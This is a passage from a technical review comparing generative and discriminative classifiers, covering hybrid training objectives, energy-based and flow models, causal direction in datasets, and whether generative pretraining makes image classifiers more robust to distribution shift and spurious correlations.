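The film reviews in one of those datasets, IMDb, average about 310 tokens, while the single sentences in another average about 25. If a model's log-probabilities are biased towards "terrible" by 0.01 per token, the bias adds 0.25 to the log-odds over a sentence and 3.1 over a full review, which multiplies the odds of "terrible" by 1.3 and 22 respectively. Dividing the total by the number of tokens, as Min and colleagues do, makes the probabilities less extreme but can't change which label scores highest, because every label is scored on the same text.

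However, generative classification does not always do worse on long texts. When the task was to predict a Yelp review's rating from one to five stars, the channel method of Min and colleagues averaged 41.5% with one example per prompt, slightly above the corrected direct method's 39.2%. Yogatama and colleagues found their widest gap between discriminative and generative models, about seven points, on the same kind of task. But the gap was only 2.6 points for telling good Yelp reviews from bad ones, so length alone does not explain the seven-point gap.

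The computation required is easier to predict. Classification takes one pass per class, so DBPedia, with 14 classes, needs 14 passes for each text, or 140 with ten paraphrases of each label. Running the passes in parallel saves time but not computation. Training is also slower. On the largest dataset used by Yogatama and colleagues, it took about two days for a generative model and six hours for a discriminative one, mainly because the generative model has to score a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words for each word it predicts.

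### Did the rating come first?

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) determine the causal direction of a text dataset by asking whether the input or the output came first and led to the other. A reporter sent to cover a match writes about goals and referees, so the topic causes the words. If a reader assigns the topic after the article is written, the words cause the label. Jin and colleagues class review sentiment as anticausal, on the view that a feeling leads someone to write the review. They class summarising and parsing as causal.

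Even for reviews, the causal direction between text and rating can vary. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three possible processes: a customer may choose a rating and then justify it, a customer may write down the good and bad points and then decide on a rating, or an annotator may guess the rating from the text. A fourth possibility is that a bad meal causes both the rating and the complaints, and neither causes the other.

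Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer from reviews whether the review or the rating came first. They assumed that a considered rating is close to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and that a quick one is close to the average of the most intense sentence and the last. If five sentences score 4, 4, 2, 5 and 5, the first average is 4 and the second is 5. A four-star rating would then suggest that the review came first, and a five-star rating that the rating did. By this rule, the rating came first in 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews. They didn't ask the writers which came first, so these figures depend on the psychological assumption being right.

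They then gave language models prompts saying which came first, the review or the rating. On Yelp reviews where the rating came first, GPT-4's F1 score was 76.8 with the matching prompt and 72.5 with the mismatched one. Where the review came first, the mismatched prompt scored higher, at 58.6 versus 54.2. Both prompts showed the review before asking for the rating, so both tested p(y|x), with different instructions.

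### Does causal direction predict the winner?

If the prediction of Schölkopf and colleagues about unlabelled data holds for text, such data should help mainly in anticausal tasks. The same principle implies that domain adaptation, here meaning further training on a little labelled data from a new domain, should work better in causal ones. Jin and colleagues collected published results to check both predictions:

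| Technique | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unlabelled text | +0.04 points (55 results) | +1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | +5.18 points (22 results) | +1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but causal and anticausal tasks also differ in other ways. Many of the causal tasks, such as translation and parsing, require long or structured outputs, while the anticausal ones mostly involve choosing from a few labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and unequal research effort could have widened the gaps.

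They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places and added random noise to the version they chose as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by about 38 points when the model predicted the cause, and by two to four when it predicted the effect. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because a model that predicts the effect has to predict random noise, which it can't learn to do however much data it has.

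None of this compares generative with discriminative classifiers. If causal direction determined which works better, the channel method should gain most where the label came before the text. Min and colleagues' results allow a rough check on three five-class sentiment datasets. On Amazon and Yelp, customers rated their own purchases and meals, whereas crowd workers labelled the film-review sentences in SST-5 after reading them. The table shows the channel method's lead over the corrected direct method.

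| Dataset | Who chose the label | All examples in one prompt | One example per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The writer | −1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Yelp | The writer | +1.3 points | +2.3 points |
| SST-5 | A reader | +12.5 points | −0.2 points |

With all the examples in one prompt, the channel method gained most on the dataset where the text came before the label, contrary to the prediction. With one example per prompt, the datasets' ranking by gain matched the prediction, but the differences were smaller than the direct method's standard deviation between runs, about five points. Changing the prompt format moved the SST-5 result by almost 13 points, even though the source of its labels stayed the same.

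## What happens when the two objectives are combined?

A model does not have to learn from one objective alone. The simplest combination gives each objective a weight, with w between 0 and 1, and maximises

(1 − w) log p(x, y) + w log p(y|x)

Since p(x, y) is p(x|y) p(y), training is purely generative at w = 0 and purely discriminative at w = 1. Splitting log p(x, y) into log p(x) + log p(y|x) gives a simpler form:

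log p(y|x) + (1 − w) log p(x)

The label term always has its full weight, and w only determines how much the input counts. Even with a small weight, the input term can be large, because a CIFAR-10 photograph takes over 3,000 times as many bits to encode as its label. The two terms are about the same size only when w is about 0.9997.

### Tying two sets of parameters

Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*, show how a purely generative fit can go wrong. They drew 200 points from each of two classes and labelled only two points per class. Each class formed a cloud much wider than it was high, but their model assumed round clouds. The purely generative fit put the boundary at a right angle to the correct one.

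A likely reason is that round clusters cover such data best when they ignore the classes. Suppose each cloud is 8 units wide and 1 high, and one lies above the other with a gap of 1 unit. A round cluster for one class has to stretch over 8 units, while two clusters that split the data into left and right halves each cover an area of only about 4 by 3. The left-right split fits the positions of 400 points better, and four labels carry too little weight to offset that. The purely discriminative fit used only the four labelled points and missed the shape of the clouds. Accuracy was highest between the purely generative and purely discriminative extremes.

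The weighted sum has a theoretical flaw, which is that it is not the likelihood of any well-defined model. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, argued that training a generative model discriminatively really means fitting a different model. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, built on this idea by giving the model two copies of its parameters, θ for predicting labels and θ̃ for modelling inputs:

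q(x, y | θ, θ̃) = p(y|x, θ) p(x|θ̃)

A prior ties the two copies of the parameters, θ and θ̃, together with a factor of exp(−‖θ − θ̃‖² / 2σ²). If the copies differ by 2, the penalty on the log scale is 200 at σ = 0.1 and 0.02 at σ = 10. A very small σ forces the copies to be equal, which recovers the generative model, while a very large σ leaves them independent, so the predictions are those of discriminative training. At intermediate values, unlabelled inputs affect θ̃, which in turn influences θ through the prior. Lasserre and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate σ when labelled data were limited.

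Loosening the tie helps only if the generative model is misspecified. Bishop and Lasserre point out that if the data came from the model, the extra flexibility would make the results worse. But correcting a misspecified model does not necessarily make it more robust. In the earlier example with two matching feet, correcting the double counting raised training accuracy but made the classifier follow the background again. Bishop and Lasserre assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so their results are not evidence about any kind of robustness.

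### The energy in a classifier's scores

A neural classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Writing f_y(x) for the score of class y, the probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing here. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this spare freedom to define a joint distribution:

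p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for the image:

p(x) = Σ_k exp f_k(x) / Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual formula for p(y|x). The energy of an image x is −log Σ_k exp f_k(x), where f_k(x) is the score for class k, so a low energy means a high density. An image with scores of 13 and 11 has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the density of one with scores of 3 and 1.

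Every classifier defines such a density, but ordinary training does not fit it to real images. The joint energy-based model is therefore trained to maximize log p(x) + log p(y|x). The second term is the standard classification objective. The first is hard to compute because it includes Z, a sum over every possible image. Training avoids computing Z by lowering the energy of training images and raising the energy of images sampled from the model. To get a sample, the program usually starts from one it stored earlier, or sometimes from random noise, and makes 20 small moves towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Each move takes about as much computation as a full training step for an ordinary classifier.

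Training often diverged. Occasionally a stored sample had much higher energy than the rest, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients and ignoring such samples, but found no remedy that didn't hurt performance. Instead, they restarted from saved checkpoints, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of moves. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the same objective and is meant to make sampling more stable and training faster. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023), Sustek attributes an imbalance between the two parts of the gradient to poor samples, and rebalances the two parts.

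The joint model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of that gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard component. An ordinary network without it reaches 93.6%. Training the same network on log p(x|y) instead gave only 30.1%. This is probably not a fair measure of generative classification, because each class then has its own unknown normalising constant, so the scores of different classes are not comparable.

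The generative term improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was 74.2% accurate but far too confident, while the joint model was 72.2% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated.

The results for detecting unfamiliar images were mixed. The table shows how often an unfamiliar image ranked as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph, so 50% is chance.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
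|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| Joint model, density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Joint model, probability of top class | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary network, probability of top class | 93% | 85% | 62% |

Unlike Glow, the joint model did not assign higher density to house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. But the ordinary network's lower confidence on house numbers was a better way to detect them than either model's density.

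Under adversarial attack, the joint model was considerably more robust than the ordinary network, but less robust than adversarially trained networks for many sizes of perturbation. Moving the attacked image a few steps towards lower energy before classifying it made the joint model more robust still, even when the attacker could compute gradients through those steps. An earlier energy-based model, trained on p(x|y) alone, classified only 49.1% of unaltered images correctly, yet it withstood large changes to every pixel better than the joint model. This suggests that the discriminative term may reduce adversarial robustness somewhat, but the two models also differ in other ways. Grathwohl and colleagues did not test natural shifts.

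### Flows with a dial

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, added a discriminative term to a normalizing flow's training objective. The flow's outputs form a round Gaussian cluster for each class. When the classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class whose cluster centre is nearest to the input's output.

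Training on class-conditional likelihood pulls each code towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres. The centres tend to collapse together, and the flow ends up modelling images almost regardless of class. Ardizzone and colleagues minimise this loss instead:

−log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

They derive it from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep information about the label and discard other information about the input. A reversible network discards nothing, so they add slight noise to the image to make the amount of retained information finite. The resulting loss is the weighted objective again, with β = 1/(1 − w), and β = 1 corresponds to ordinary class-conditional likelihood. Their results on CIFAR-10 were:

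| Training | Classification error | Bits per value | Calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional likelihood (β = 1) | 61.8% | 4.81 | 12.6% | 73.9% |
| β = 3,072 | 10.3% | 5.25 | 1.3% | 68.8% |
| Label term only | 8.7% | 17.27 | 4.0% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet | 6.5% | – | 6.2% | – |

Making the label count about 3,000 times as much cut the classification error by more than 50 percentage points and worsened the generative fit by less than half a bit per value. It also gave the best-calibrated probabilities. Detection became worse as the label term gained weight, and it was never good on shrunken ImageNet photographs, where all the flows scored between 54% and 56%.

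The flow can also generate images of each class, which gives some idea of what it has learned. For frogs it produced only textures, and Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that it recognised frogs by texture alone. If so, even a model that has to account for every pixel can classify without using shape or other features.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled the method up to ImageNet. They matched the flow's design to a ResNet-50 as far as possible, although the flow has about twice as many parameters. They tested it on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The two corruption scores in the table are better when lower, and the relative score counts only the errors that corruption adds. (β is on a different scale from the one in the CIFAR-10 experiments.)

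| β | Accuracy | Bits per value | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Detection of corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 98.5 | 116 | 67.9% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.1 | 92.5 | 119 | 73.6% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.4 | 86.8 | 117 | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.7 | 83.1 | 113 | 55.8% |
| Label term only | 76.3% | 47.0 | 83.4 | 114 | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 78.2 | 109 | – |

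Putting more weight on the label did not weaken the flow's resistance to corruption. Its corruption error fell, mostly because it also became more accurate on clean images, and its relative score hardly changed. The ResNet-50 was better than every flow on both measures. However, detection got worse, and with the label term alone it was worse than chance. Every flow scored below 50% at detecting snow.

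The more generative flows were also less overconfident. At β = 1, about 1.2% of the predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence were wrong, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet-50. Adversarial perturbations had to be roughly twice as large to fool the flows as to fool the ResNet-50.

The only evidence on natural shifts comes from Chen and colleagues, who included the β = 1 flow in their comparison of ImageNet classifiers. The flow recognised 14.6% of sketches and 3.2% of ImageNet-A photographs, but it scored only 51.1% on ordinary photographs when choosing among 100 classes, while Mackowiak and colleagues report 67.3% among 1,000. Choosing among fewer classes should be easier, so something in the set-up may have gone wrong. Chen and colleagues also tested only one value of β, so their result cannot show what the label term does under natural shifts.

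### Correcting a classifier one image at a time

*Diffusion-TTA* (Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues, 2023) combines a trained discriminative classifier with a trained diffusion model. The classifier assigns each class a probability for a test image. The method then averages the diffusion model's internal vectors for the class names, weighted by those probabilities, and uses the result in place of a caption. It then measures the denoising error, as a diffusion classifier does.

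Suppose the classifier gives "duck" 60% and "gull" 40%. If a little more "gull" in the mixture would lower the generative model's error, the gradient changes the classifier's weights to make "gull" more probable. After several updates, the classifier gives its final answer. The procedure needs no label for the test image but takes about 55 seconds per image. Averaging the two models' predictions brought little improvement.

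The diffusion model in the ImageNet experiments had learned from ImageNet alone, and the updates changed its weights as well as the classifier's. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the updates, starting afresh for each image:

| Test set | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% → 77.2% | 75.7% → 77.6% | 81.9% → 83.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.1% → 63.8% | 61.0% → 64.4% | 70.9% → 71.5% |
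| ImageNet-A | 1.4% → 6.1% | 9.0% → 11.2% | 22.7% → 25.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 34.6% → 39.7% | 45.2% → 46.5% | 47.8% → 49.7% |
| Images with altered textures | 7.7% → 12.3% | 15.8% → 21.3% | 20.2% → 22.6% |
| Strong pixel noise | 2.6% → 4.5% | 39.5% → 41.4% | 16.4% → 21.0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, including under natural shifts. But the ResNet-18 gained most on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so much of its improvement is in general accuracy rather than robustness. After the updates, its scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 were about the same as those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which isn't evidence of effective robustness.

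The updated ResNet-18 nearly matches a diffusion classifier of the same type on ImageNet but is 14 points behind it on ImageNet-A. Having a weak discriminative classifier give the answer therefore seems to lose much of the generator's advantage on ImageNet-A. The updated ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, beats the diffusion classifier and its own earlier score on both tests. Prabhudesai and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks or the detection of unfamiliar images.

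The method also depends on the diffusion model not sharing the classifier's mistake. If both had learned from photographs in which gulls were nearly always over water, the diffusion model's feedback on a photograph of a gull in a forest could push the classifier further from the right answer.

### Eleven settings of one network

Chang Ortega and colleagues, whose work on shape bias was discussed earlier, trained joint energy-based models at eleven weights, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). The gradients of the two objectives can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so the team rescaled the generative gradient to match the discriminative one. Without this step, the nominal weight would poorly reflect the actual balance between the objectives.

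On each of six benchmarks comparing the models with people, an intermediate weight was best. At a weight of 0.3, the image regions the model relied on agreed best with those people had picked out. Its uncertainty about ambiguous CIFAR-10 images was closest to people's at 0.8. On the 17 sets of altered images that Jaini and colleagues had used, error consistency with people also peaked at an intermediate weight, though it stayed below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

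The purely generative model was unlikely to do well on some of these tests, because it had never learned to categorise. The test of how glossy a surface looks is fairer, because Chang Ortega and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the purely generative model's internal features for that test. The purely discriminative model agreed with people's judgements better than the purely generative one, and a model trained on an even mixture of the two objectives agreed better still. An earlier study found that a generative model did better than a discriminative one on this task, but those two models also had different architectures.

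Shape bias fell steadily as the weight on the discriminative objective increased. The benchmarks did not include adversarial attacks or the detection of unfamiliar images. Adding discriminative training after generative training has also had mixed results. For example, contrastive fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet but not on sketches.

None of these image experiments planted a spurious feature in the training data. The closest test is on text, with label-last models, which train on the same two terms as the joint energy-based model. Their worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was the lowest of three methods in one study and the highest in the other.

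## Does generative pretraining make ordinary classifiers more robust?

A label-last model learns p(x) and p(y|x) together. A developer can also train a model to learn them in sequence, by first training a network to fill in or generate unlabelled images and then training a classifier on the network's internal features. The result is an ordinary discriminative classifier that never scores an image under each class, so the arguments from Bayes' rule do not apply to it. Its claimed advantage is that a network trained to model whole images will have features for the bird as well as the forest, which the classifier can then use. Whether this is true is a separate question from whether classifying with p(x|y) has an advantage.

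### Learning features from pixels

Masked autoencoding hides most of an image and trains a network to restore it. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each photograph into 196 patches, hid a random 75% of them and gave the other 49 to an encoder. A small decoder then predicted the hidden pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

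L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²

After this training they discarded the decoder and kept the encoder for recognition.

Autoregressive pixel prediction, the method behind iGPT, puts the pixels in a fixed order and minimises −Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}). Autoregressive classifiers use the same sum, but with each term also conditioned on the label. Pixel prediction needs large networks. According to He and colleagues, a linear classifier reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet using features from an iGPT with 6.8 billion parameters, and 75.8% using features from a masked autoencoder with 304 million parameters.

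Diffusion features come from a network that is also trained without labels. It learns to predict the noise added to an image by minimising the loss E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add a chosen amount of noise to a photograph, run it through the frozen network, and train a small classifier on the activations of one block. Classifying an image takes a single pass through the network, however many classes there are.

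The main alternatives also train without labels, but they do not predict pixels. Contrastive and related methods, such as SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, make two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. They train the network to give both copies similar features while preventing it from giving every image the same features.

### Probing and fine-tuning

Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate in-distribution, but *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can do worse than linear probing when the distribution shift is large.

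A very small network illustrates their explanation. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ and b₂ both equal to 1, and the classifier multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0. A probe trains only v and learns v = 1, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in training, so the network now gives x₂ only 79% of its proper weight. Fine-tuning that starts from the probe's v = 1 doesn't change the features, because the training error is already zero.

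Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts:

| Method | Average in-distribution | Average under shift | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 27.8% |
| Probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 45.7% |

Probing first and then fine-tuning gave the best averages, 85.7% and 68.9%. Fine-tuning beat probing on the two mildest shifts, and could also beat it when the pretrained features were poorer. All the pretrained networks, including CLIP, were contrastive, so the results may not carry over to masked autoencoders.

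The theory concerns directions missing from the training data, which are not quite the same as shortcuts. Fine-tuning can also bring back a shortcut more directly. If forests predict landbirds in the new training set, the gradient from the labels strengthens any background features the network has, and gradient starvation can then limit how much the network learns about the bird itself. Probing leaves the features unchanged, but its linear classifier learns from the same labels and can still put most of its weight on the background features.

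### Masked autoencoders on altered ImageNet

Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned masked autoencoders on ImageNet and compared them, on four variants of the dataset, with networks of the same design trained from scratch on the labels. Both kinds of network were trained only on ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the masked autoencoder's result, then the supervised network's.

| Test | 86 million parameters | 304 million | 632 million |
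|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.6%, 82.3% | 85.9%, 82.6% | 86.9%, 83.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 35.9%, 27.2% | 57.1%, 29.6% | 68.2%, 33.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.3%, 49.4% | 59.9%, 50.9% | 64.4%, 50.3% |
| Sketches | 34.5%, 35.6% | 45.3%, 37.5% | 49.6%, 38.0% |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 51.7, 45.8 | 41.8, 42.3 | 33.8, 41.3 |

The largest masked autoencoder beats its supervised counterpart by 35 points on ImageNet-A, but by fewer than four on ImageNet itself. The smallest does worse than its supervised counterpart on three of the four ImageNet variants. If reconstruction simply produced more robust features, we would expect some advantage at every size. He and colleagues mention that the larger supervised networks tended to overfit, so pretraining may have helped mainly by letting a big network keep learning from 1.3 million photographs. The masked autoencoders also trained for much longer,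 with 1,600 passes through the data before fine-tuning, while the larger supervised networks had 200 in all.

The masked autoencoder's lead also depends on the supervised baseline. *SupMAE* (2022) averages scores on the four variants, counting corruption as 100 minus the error, and puts the small masked autoencoder 2.4 points above DeiT, a supervised network. By the same formula, the supervised network of He and colleagues scores 41.6 and their masked autoencoder 41.8, so a better supervised recipe removes almost all of the lead. Adding a label loss to the masked pretraining raised the average to 43.6.

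Contrastive pretraining did about as well at this size. *MultiMAE* (2022) compares fine-tuned networks of one architecture. DINO and the masked autoencoder are within about a point of each other on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches, but on corruptions the masked autoencoder has the highest error of the five networks, 51.6 compared with 45.5 for DINO. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) found that hiding 75% of an image during pretraining gave more robust features than hiding 25%, while hiding 10% or 90% hurt.

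### Features that survive a shortcut

None of those tests has a planted correlation, but some that Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) ran in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* do. They trained networks as autoencoders, with contrastive and related methods, and with supervision, using the same images and augmentation for all. Then they froze each network and trained two linear classifiers on its features, one using the original training data and the other using a small amount of shifted data.

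In one dataset, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a plane. In training, 0 always comes with a car and 1 with a plane, and after the shift the pairs are random. Another dataset shows coloured shapes whose colour gives away the shape in training. The table shows accuracy with the original classifier, then with the retrained one. (Shi and colleagues report the retrained accuracy and the gain from retraining, and the original accuracy is the difference.)

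| Task after the shift | Autoencoders | Contrastive and related | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane beside a digit | 50.6% → 79.9% | 51.3% → 86.1% | 50.7% → 51.5% |
| Shape of a coloured figure | 33.4% → 52.5% | 33.4% → 82.7% | 33.3% → 44.0% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 55.2% → 86.9% | 81.0% → 89.8% | 79.4% → 86.8% |
| FMoW, worst region | 15.5% → 22.8% | 22.3% → 29.6% | 28.7% → 35.6% |

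The top row is the best evidence that reconstruction can preserve core features that supervised training drops. A linear classifier could recover almost nothing about the car or plane from the supervised network's features, but it could recover a lot from the autoencoders' features. Supervised training doesn't always drop core features. The Waterbirds networks of Kirichenko and colleagues kept features of the bird, though they had been pretrained on ImageNet.

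However, every method performs at chance in the first two rows until someone retrains the classifier. The feature was available but the classifier didn't use it, much as a text classifier on CivilComments didn't benefit from also learning to predict the words. Retraining also requires knowing about the shortcut, in order to collect examples where it fails.

On Camelyon17, the autoencoders do much worse than supervised training with the original final-layer classifier, but about as well with the retrained one. Shi and colleagues also made a version of the dataset in which the hospital perfectly predicted the label during training. With retrained classifiers, the autoencoders came first on this version at 83.1%, followed by the contrastive group at 80.9% and the supervised network at 73.4%. With the original classifiers, the autoencoders came last at 65.1%, behind the contrastive group at 76.8%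 and the supervised network at 67.5%.

Shi and colleagues also emphasise that autoencoders lose the least accuracy under shift. On FMoW this is a doubtful advantage, because the autoencoders started with the lowest accuracy and the supervised network was still the most accurate under shift.

### Where the capacity goes

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, one for the brightness of the background, with a variance of 100, and one for the shape of the feet, with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that can store only one number will store the brightness, because that leaves an average squared error of 1 instead of 100. It does this whether or not the background is related to the species.

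In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found something similar in real photographs. They split small ImageNet pictures into directions of high and low pixel variance. A network that saw only the high-variance part, which held 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one that saw only a low-variance part holding 20% reached 55%. Their autoencoders learned the high-variance part first, so they learned the features most useful for recognition late in training. By their measure, reconstruction and classification were well aligned for images without backgrounds but much less so for more realistic ones. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could also range in accuracy from 50% to almost 90% on ten ImageNet classes.

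They proved that masking can reduce this mismatch and that adding Gaussian noise does not. The noise result may not carry over to diffusion networks, because the analysis relies heavily on linear models and diffusion networks learn features good enough to classify ImageNet.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when the problem is serious. For linear models with a single useful feature, reconstruction needs less carefully chosen augmentation than contrastive-style methods if every irrelevant feature has lower variance than the useful one, and more carefully chosen augmentation if every irrelevant feature has higher variance. With enough data, supervised learning ignores the irrelevant features under any augmentation, since the labels show that they don't matter.

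They then trained linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on corrupted images. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, the masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. However, the theory assumes that irrelevant features are independent of the label. If the background predicts the label in training, training on labels no longer keeps a supervised network from relying on the background.

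A representation that records the background helps with some tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, built Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained on two billion web images. It estimated distances in indoor scenes better than DINOv3, a larger successor to DINO (an error of 0.268 against 0.320), but did worse in linear probing on ImageNet. ImageNet photographs made up about 10% of the images DINOv3 processed during training, whereas Pixio's training data did not deliberately include any. The choice of training data can matter more than the objective. When Yang and colleagues trained Pixio on ImageNet's 1.3 million images instead of the two billion, with the same total amount of training, the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features rose from 59.5% to 77.2%, while its distance estimates got worse.

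### Current models, and which layer to probe

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared four frozen networks of 307 million parameters: DINOv2, DINOv3, a supervised network, and AIMv2, which was trained to predict image patches and captions autoregressively. They probed each network at its final output and at an activation inside its last layer. For the corruption tests, they trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 images. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife photographs from WILDS.

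| Test and place probed | Supervised | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise, final output | 74.5% | 85.3% | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur, final output | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| iWildCam, final output | 62.8% | 70.1% | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| iWildCam, inner activation | 66.3% | 72.2% | 72.9% | 71.3% |

The autoregressive network matches DINOv3 on blurred images but is 12 points behind on noisy ones. On iWildCam it comes first or third depending on which layer is probed, so a ranking from one layer means little. The four networks also learned from different data, and AIMv2's captions contain information about objects that pixels alone don't provide.

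Switching from probing to fine-tuning can also reverse a ranking. Kaiming He and colleagues found that MoCo v3, a contrastive method, beat their masked autoencoder under linear probing, by 77.6% to 75.8%, but lost once they fine-tuned even one block of each. The choice of evaluation method seems to matter for video models too. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a comparison of video encoders, the gap in accuracy between a linear probe and nearest-neighbour matching was largest for V-JEPA models, which predict features of the missing video instead of its pixels. How V-JEPA compares with the other encoders therefore depends partly on which of these two classifiers is used.

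Using diffusion features also requires choosing a noise level. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) selects the block and noise level with the best validation accuracy for each model. The most relevant test under natural shift is *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026), which trained linear classifiers on frozen diffusion features to identify plankton. The features were competitive with supervised baselines, beat other self-supervised methods, and stayed accurate on plankton from other times and places. Plankton images usually show one organism on a plain background, the kind of image for which Balestriero and LeCun found reconstruction and classification best aligned.

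Yagoda and colleagues tested adversarial attacks instead. On CIFAR-10, one classifier on diffusion features kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, while an ordinary fine-tuned network fell to 0%. But the same classifier scored only 44% under APGD, one of the attacks in that set. The full set should lower accuracy at least as much as any single attack in it, so these figures are probably unreliable.

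The closest comparisons on planted shortcuts in real photographs don't include generative pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared starting points for the same ResNet-50 on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA. The network started from random weights, supervised pretraining or one of three self-supervised methods, none of which reconstructs images. Supervised pretraining performed slightly better than the rest. *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (2021) also found that a supervised network relied less on Waterbirds backgrounds than a contrastive one. A direct test of generative pretraining would add a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model to such a comparison, use the same pretraining images for every model, and train the classifiers only on the biased data.

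## What must be added to separate causes from correlates?

In a hypothetical collection of photographs, half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and bird and background match 90% of the time. One model of this collection generates the bird first, with equal odds of a waterbird or a landbird, then adds the matching background 90% of the time. Another generates the background first, with equal odds of water or land, then adds the matching bird 90% of the time. Under both models, 45% of photographs show a waterbird on water, 45% a landbird on land, and 5% each of the two mismatches. The two models fit any set of photographs equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

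A common cause could also explain why bird and background match in 90% of photographs. Suppose photographers travel to the coast or inland equally often, and bird and background each match the trip 94.7% of the time, independently of each other. They would then match each other in 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 90% of photographs.

The three models differ once someone intervenes, for instance by choosing each background with a separate coin toss. The table shows how often bird and background then match:

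| Model | No intervention | Someone sets the background | Someone sets the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird causes background | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Background causes bird | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Trip causes both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

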